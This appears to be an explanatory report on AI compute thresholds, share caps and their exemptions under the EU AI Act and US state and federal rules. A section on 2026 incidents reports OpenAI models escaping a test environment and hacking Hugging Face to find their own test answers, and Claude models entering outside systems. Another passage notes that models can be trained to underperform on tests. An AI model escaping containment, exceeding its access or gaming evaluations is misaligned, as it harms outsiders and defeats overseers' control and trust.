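# Compute thresholds and concentration limits on frontier AI developers, and their exemptions

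## What compute limits are and why they are proposed

Compute limits are rules that tie what an artificial intelligence (AI) company must or may do to the computing power, or "compute", it uses or holds. A limit can apply to a single model or to a whole company. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, but a company that accepts those duties may train as large a model as it likes. A country could instead forbid any company from holding more than a fifth of the AI compute on its territory, regardless of what the company's models can do.

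The European figure is a threshold, a level that a developer may lawfully cross but above which duties begin. A ceiling is an absolute level that nobody may exceed. A ban on any training run above 10^27 operations would set one. The one-fifth rule is a share cap, which limits the fraction of a total that one holder may have. An allocation limit sets a minimum or maximum for the fraction of a company's own compute that goes to one kind of work. For example, a rule could require every developer to use a tenth of its compute for safety research, which a company of any size could do.

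### Counting compute

A developer uses compute in three stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Inference is running the trained model, for customers or inside the company. One request uses very little compute, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that all the requests to a widely used model can together use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training.

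Whether a limit is exceeded therefore depends heavily on the counted compute, meaning the compute that the rule includes. According to the same article, there is no agreed standard even for "training compute". Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, not test runs or post-training, whereas the AI Act adds several of these stages together.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a FLOP cap, which restricts the operations an actor may use in a given period, from a hardware cap, which restricts the combined speed of the chips it may own. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would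 allow five of Nvidia's H100 chips or 16 of the older A100s. A company under a hardware cap alone could still reach any total by running its chips for longer, and a FLOP cap on each training run would not stop it from accumulating chips. This is presumably why some proposals use both. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, together with a limit on the rate of computation.

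Share caps also require a common unit for adding up different kinds of chips. The usual one is the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A cap of one-fifth of the world total would then have allowed a single company about three million, and that allowance would have grown each time a rival bought chips.

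An alternative unit, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800, equivalent to roughly 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second or half as many 16-bit ones. Chips generally slow down in proportion to the length of the numbers they process, so the two units rank most hardware alike. Both are based on chips' stated specifications, but real speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips. An index for inference that appeared on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page in November 2026 includes both factors. A company close to a share cap could be above it on one measure and below it on another. The drafter must also choose between counting the compute a company owns and the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these as separate quantities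 because many developers rent.

For a single training run the arithmetic is simpler. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter costs about twice as much again. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

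6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 3.6 times the European threshold. (For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula takes only those.) The same total should come out of the hardware records. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second; if training achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 of them would finish the job in about 104 days. The European guidelines accept either route, as the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains: a developer may track its chip use or estimate from the model's architecture.

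### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. This is probably the main practical advantage of using compute, since nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. The link between compute and ability is based on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises along with data and model size. Useful and dangerous abilities tend to increase too, but much less smoothly.

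Compute thresholds are also attractive because training a frontier model is expensive. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates of $70 million to $290 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford lawyers and testers but not to universities and small firms. As compute gets cheaper, however, a fixed FLOP threshold covers smaller developers too. For this reason, a 2024 California bill, which was vetoed, paired its threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

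Compute is also physical, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern because large data centres draw a lot of power and are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, operations can be counted, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making advanced chips. Much later work repeats this argument. The advantage is partly theoretical so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British arrangements all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

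### How good a proxy it is

Most regulators want to limit harm, and compute is an imperfect proxy for it. Some dangerous tools need very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, to look for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Any threshold designed for large language models would be far too high to cover it.

Compute limits on large general-purpose models are hard to set because better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold improvement a year, at which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The rate is disputed, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60 times a year. A ceiling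 meant to keep some ability out of reach would have to fall to a ninth of its original level over two years at the low estimate, and to 1/3,600 at the high one.

Small developers may not get all of this gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so much of what looks like steady invention may result from growing compute budgets. The evidence is partly extrapolation, but if it holds, a ceiling set well below the frontier would lose its effect more slowly than the headline rates imply.

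Inference is the harder problem for rules that count only training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, as when a model works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in one pass but might require only 10^24 if the developer lets the model reason for longer or try repeatedly. The European, American and British instruments that the paper surveys all attach their duties to training and none to inference. Extending them to inference would be a large step because, as Barnett points out, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a regulator who wanted to control its use would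 have to monitor far smaller sites. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of reasoning turn out to need large clusters, a regime that already monitors large clusters would cover them.

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and some would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the cutoff. Direct tests of a model's abilities are the obvious substitute, but they have no common standard, a developer can train a model to score badly on purpose, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that none exists.

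Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and this matters more for a ceiling than for a threshold. A threshold that catches a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, whereas a ceiling prevents the model from being trained. A proxy that is adequate for reporting requirements may therefore be too crude for a ban on training.

### What each reason would limit

People who want limits on AI developers want them for different reasons, and the reasons do not all lead to training compute.

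If the worry is dangerous capability, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, the aim is to limit what a model can do, whoever owns it. Training FLOP is a proxy for that capability. Some legislators would target capability directly. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do and uses no fixed compute number.

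The pace of development is a separate concern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that faster progress could merit extra safety measures whatever its cause, because other risks, from cyberattack to job losses, would grow with it. The relevant measure is the compute used for AI research over a year, including the many experiments that never become a product. A cap on each training run would not limit most of that compute. Even broader caps may achieve less than expected. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined a catalogue of past innovations to estimate how many would have been possible under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

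The concern about private power is how much compute one company controls in total, for both training and inference. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute yields better models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more compute, while outside researchers lack the means to check the company's claims. The concern about competition is similar but calls for a different measure, which is each company's share of particular markets. Five companies with a fifth of the compute each might compete fiercely, and each might still be more powerful than a government would like. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds concentration both within and across the layers of the industry, which implies that a regulator should look at ownership that spans chips, cloud services and models. Representative Pramila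 Jayapal's proposed charter system would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Some competition scholars reject the premise and argue that fast followers erode the lead that expensive training buys.

Financial stability depends on debt, share values and the commitments that companies make to one another, and hardly at all on the number of computing operations. IANS (2026) reported that companies associated with AI account for more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500 index of American shares. A sharp fall in their value could spread stress through the financial system. A developer that rents all its chips with borrowed money could pose more of this risk than one that owns a larger number of chips outright.

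These aims can also conflict. Dividing compute among more companies would help competition but might also speed up the race between them. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but list the centralisation of power among its dangers.

### Rules that change what a limit covers

Whichever quantity a limit uses, its effect depends partly on its exemptions and waivers. An exemption leaves a category of activity, model or holder outside the limit. A waiver lets an authority permit someone to exceed the limit, case by case. Some proposals for a ceiling on training include something like an exemption for a multinational safety consortium, or something like a waiver for individual runs with strong evidence of safety.

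An aggregation rule treats affiliated or jointly controlled holders as one. Without it, a parent company with 18 percent of a country's compute and a subsidiary with 6 percent would each satisfy a 20 percent cap. An anti-circumvention rule prohibits arrangements whose purpose or effect is to escape the limit. *Beyond Training* reports four possible ways around training thresholds from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a finished model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference. A developer may have sound engineering reasons for any of them, which makes a test of purpose hard to apply.

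## The European Union's training-compute threshold and its exemptions

The AI Act applies two sets of duties to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every company that places such a model on the European market, called its provider, must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangers and reduce them. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but providers and regulators can both argue against that presumption.

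### How a model comes to carry the extra duties

The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Technical tests and benchmarks can establish that a model has them, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities, without a test, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

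Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider then has to report itself within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that it will. A developer that has reserved enough chips for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows before training starts that its model will meet the condition, so the notice can be due months before the model is finished.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the compute threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. This route should become more useful as frontier models use more compute and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP becomes unremarkable.

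The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute (or its cost, time or energy use as a proxy), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how widely people use the model. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have the same duties as the provider of one trained with ten times as much. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider that tried and failed to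 rebut the presumption that applies above the compute threshold.

Designation partly makes up for the weakness of training compute as a proxy, because the Commission can designate a small but very capable model that falls below the threshold. However, someone has to notice the model first. In principle, a provider must also notify the Commission if its smaller model matches the best ones, but whether it matches them is a matter of judgement, and a company is far less likely to report itself on that basis than for crossing a numerical threshold.

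All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Huijts, a lawyer at the firm Geradin Partners, lists the additional duties for systemic-risk models as evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed it.

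### Keeping the number current

Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change with the technology and work alongside benchmarks. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

Article 51 gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because computing becomes cheaper. Raising it seems closer to the Act's approach, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a periodic review. The Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

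The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Among many other changes, the regulation softened the duty to make staff literate in AI and extended some allowances for small firms to slightly larger ones.

More models are crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI had identified over 30 by the middle of 2025. No firm figure exists for the end of 2026, but it must be considerably higher. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders otherwise depend on estimates, because many developers do not disclose their training compute.

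### Which compute counts

The Act leaves the rules for counting training compute to guidelines, which the Commission published on 18 July 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Around the time the guidelines were published, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Those counts use the threshold for the basic duties, and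 the threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher.

For both thresholds, a provider must count all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning therefore crosses the systemic-risk threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. Synthetic data counts even though producing it is a form of inference. Ordinary inference for customers does not count, and neither, on this wording, do experiments that guide the design but produce parameters the developer discards.

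The threshold applies to the training compute of each model, not to a company's combined total. A developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, 9 × 10^25 in all, and none would meet the presumption.

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, and the guidelines had to settle when such a company becomes a provider itself. The Commission chose one-third. If C is the compute that went into the original model and M is the compute that the second company adds, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model when

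M > C / 3.

A company that modifies a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 29 days of work for 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. A bank that adapts the model to its own documents with 10^22 FLOP uses a thousandth of the limit. A company that adds 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP is not a provider either, even though the finished model contains 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If the company adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it becomes a provider, and because the total is 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, its model falls under the presumption of systemic risk.

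If the second company does not know C, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 when it is not, as Freshfields explains. For the same base model, the limit drops from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore a provider only if the original developer keeps C secret. Few frontier developers publish this figure, so the stricter limit may well be the one that usually applies.

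The one-third threshold is weak against successive modifications by different companies. Two unrelated companies could each add 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing a model from 3 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25, without either of them passing the threshold. Orrick explains that the original developer's own later training remains part of the same model, so the developer cannot keep a model below 10^25 by dividing one large run into several smaller ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the model's lifecycle as a unit, which would probably also cover a developer that paid a subsidiary to do the extra training.

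### What the Act leaves out

#### Military and national security uses

Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* adds that defence has its own policy framework under public international law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* text applies the exemption regardless of the type of entity, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army.

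The exemption covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry must still meet the duties for the model, and only the ministry's own system is exempt. If a police force later used a military system for ordinary law enforcement, that use would come under the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a very large model built only for an army, because the exemption refers to AI systems whereas the 10^25 threshold applies to models. However, Article 2 also protects member states' powers over national security in general terms, so the Commission would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the Act covers such a model.

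#### Scientific research

To protect the freedom of science, the Act exempts systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to study how learning works and have no obligations to the Commission, as long as it did not also offer the model as a chat service.

The exemption is hard to apply to a commercial laboratory's model that does only AI research. A literal reading might cover the model, but the research serves to build products, so "sole purpose of scientific research" is a strained description. This matters more as AI does a growing share of AI research, because the exemption could then cover some of the most capable models in existence.

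#### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) contains a broader exclusion, which covers any research, testing or development activity on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The only exception in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal is testing in real-world conditions, which stays within the Act. The exclusion exists because developers test many versions they never release, and the Act is mainly a product law that applies to what companies sell.

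The Act leaves a gap for models that a developer keeps for itself. It applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Recital 97 narrows the gap somewhat by treating a model as marketed when the provider builds it into its own product, unless the model serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes most of a laboratory's code is "essential" to the laboratory's products.

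Ansari cites legal analysis by Pistillo which finds that the Act covers internally deployed AI systems, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to them. The Act may also not apply to models used only outside the Union. An American company that runs an unreleased model on American servers for American staff has arguably neither marketed it nor put it into service in the Union. The company could train that model with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and reasonably argue that it has no duties under the Act until release.

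#### Open source

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation or supply information to the companies that build on them. The rationale is that anyone can inspect an open model, which already provides much of this information. These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. The Commission's guidelines also set conditions on the licence, and a provider that makes money from the model loses the exemption, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

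The exemption does not cover open models with systemic risk. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP qualifies for it, but one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the full set of duties unless its provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. This is the only exemption in the Act with a built-in size limit. The limit is sensible because a highly capable model is no less dangerous when anyone can download it, and the provider can no longer withdraw it. After release, though, the one-third rule leaves most people who modify the model without provider duties of their own.

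#### Older models

Older models also have a temporary exemption. The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). This exemption quickly becomes less important because developers replace their leading models within months.

### The 2026 incidents as a test of the research exemption

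In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment while the company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. On 9 July, an agent found an unknown weakness in a component of the environment and used it to reach the open internet. The agent then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its own test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The two models had generated more than 700 agents that worked together, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

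Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. The cause was a configuration error that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points. Officials confirmed that both companies told the Commission before they went public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

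The Act arguably does not cover these events, because the companies were testing and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. Huijts concludes that internal research models and pre-market tests generally fall outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents like these. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers take the same view.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave the opposite reading. The Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but they would become applicable if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is reasonable policy, since the case for leaving tests alone is much weaker once a test damages outsiders, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends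 on whether the model has reached the market, and no clause in the article ends it when a test goes wrong. The nearest support is the exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape.

The Commission has better arguments. One depends on which two models took part. OpenAI confirmed that its flagship model, Sol, was one of them, according to The Next Web. If Sol was already on sale in the EU on 9 July, a test that day did not come before its release, and the exclusion would not obviously apply. Each model would have to be assessed separately, and the Commission has asked the companies which models were responsible.

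Another argument relies on Article 55, which sets duties for providers of systemic-risk models. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) notes that a provider must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. On this view, the breach would be the poor risk assessment, and the attack on Hugging Face would be evidence of it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who similarly described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The two-week notice also supports this reading, because if it can fall due while a model is still in training, at least one duty begins before the model reaches the market. The companies can reply that Article 2(8) excludes pre-market activity from the whole Regulation,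 including Article 55, and this reply is strong for an unreleased model.

The duties have applied to providers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office does this work, and Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The escapes happened in the last weeks before the Commission gained these powers, so the companies may dispute whether it can fine them for those escapes.

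So far the Commission has asked for information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. In one group of requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. By mid-October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

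The Commission's questions became more specific on 6 November, when Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told ECO and other journalists that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the office still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. These gaps are a serious practical problem because the law relies on developers to report their compute and their accidents.

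The replies arrived on 24 November, and the Commission was still assessing them as of 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has found no breach and imposed no fine. If it does either and the companies appeal, the EU's courts would have to decide how far the exemption for testing extends.

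## American laws and bills that combine compute with company size

The European threshold applies to each model separately, regardless of the company's size. American rules began the same way, with a threshold ten times higher, and later added tests of company revenue. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to report their safety tests. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later put the same 10^26 figure into law (DLA Piper, 2025).

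### SB 1047 and its cost test

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100 hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If prices had fallen by 30 percent, a model just above the compute threshold would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it. The dollar threshold would then have determined which models were covered.

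Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of these laws, gives the compute threshold as 10^25 FLOP, but the bill's final text set it at 3 × 10^25.

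An early version of the bill also contained a "limited duty exemption". Before training began, a developer could certify that its model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after later modification. The model would then be exempt from most of the duties even though it exceeded the compute threshold. European rules similarly let a developer argue against the presumption of systemic risk, but this exemption let the developer decide the question itself, before there was a model to test. Later amendments removed the exemption.

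Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

### SB 53

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It omits the first bill's cost test and duty of care, and consists mostly of disclosure requirements. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), divides developers into two tiers.

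A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started a training run meant to exceed that. It must publish a short report with each new model, including the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

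A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The European AI Act arguably does not cover internal use before a model's release, so the Californian law goes further on this point.

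The penalty clause, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, applies only to the upper tier, large frontier developers. A smaller developer that ignored its reporting duties would break the law but face no civil penalty under that clause. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

The compute total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but not inference for customers. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The text does not mention synthetic data, which the European guidelines include, so a developer could be above the threshold if synthetic data is counted and below it if not. A start-up that adds 10^22 FLOP to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 is probably not covered, because a frontier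 developer must itself have used the required amount of compute.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. All of the group's revenue counts, including revenue from unrelated businesses. For example, a laboratory with no sales that belongs to a supermarket group with $20 billion in revenue becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a 10^26-operation training run. The revenue of an investor with a large stake but no control does not count, though the act does not define control.

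The affiliate rule applies to revenue, not compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company then adds 4 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has itself used that much compute. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would probably cover the two companies together. California's act contains no such definition.

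SB 53 has few express exemptions, and none for universities, open models or research. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. CSIS found three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. The true number was surely higher, because some training runs are undisclosed.

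### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. It combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models (small models that learn from the outputs of a larger one) if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS suggests this provision was a reaction to R1, the cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies California's two tiers and affiliate rule almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

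The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds an exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions. The university exemption has little effect at present because hardly any university can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

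New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the act contains no ground for refusing one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. The ownership lists may be more useful, since a regulator cannot apply an affiliate rule without knowing who owns whom.

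Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Large frontier developers must have their compliance audited every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed text that preceded the signed act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds and affiliate rule as California's law. It has no exemption for universities, so a private university such as Northwestern, whose revenue is well above $500 million, would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold. Government laboratories appear to be outside both the Illinois and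 New York laws, because both define a person by a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

### Federal drafts and Anthropic's framework

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed one, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft largely follows the states' definitions but exempts any developer with gross revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic duties. Large frontier developers would need an audit by a federally licensed organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

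The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Together, the two provisions would fully exempt a developer below $50 million, since the state duties would lapse and no federal ones would replace them.

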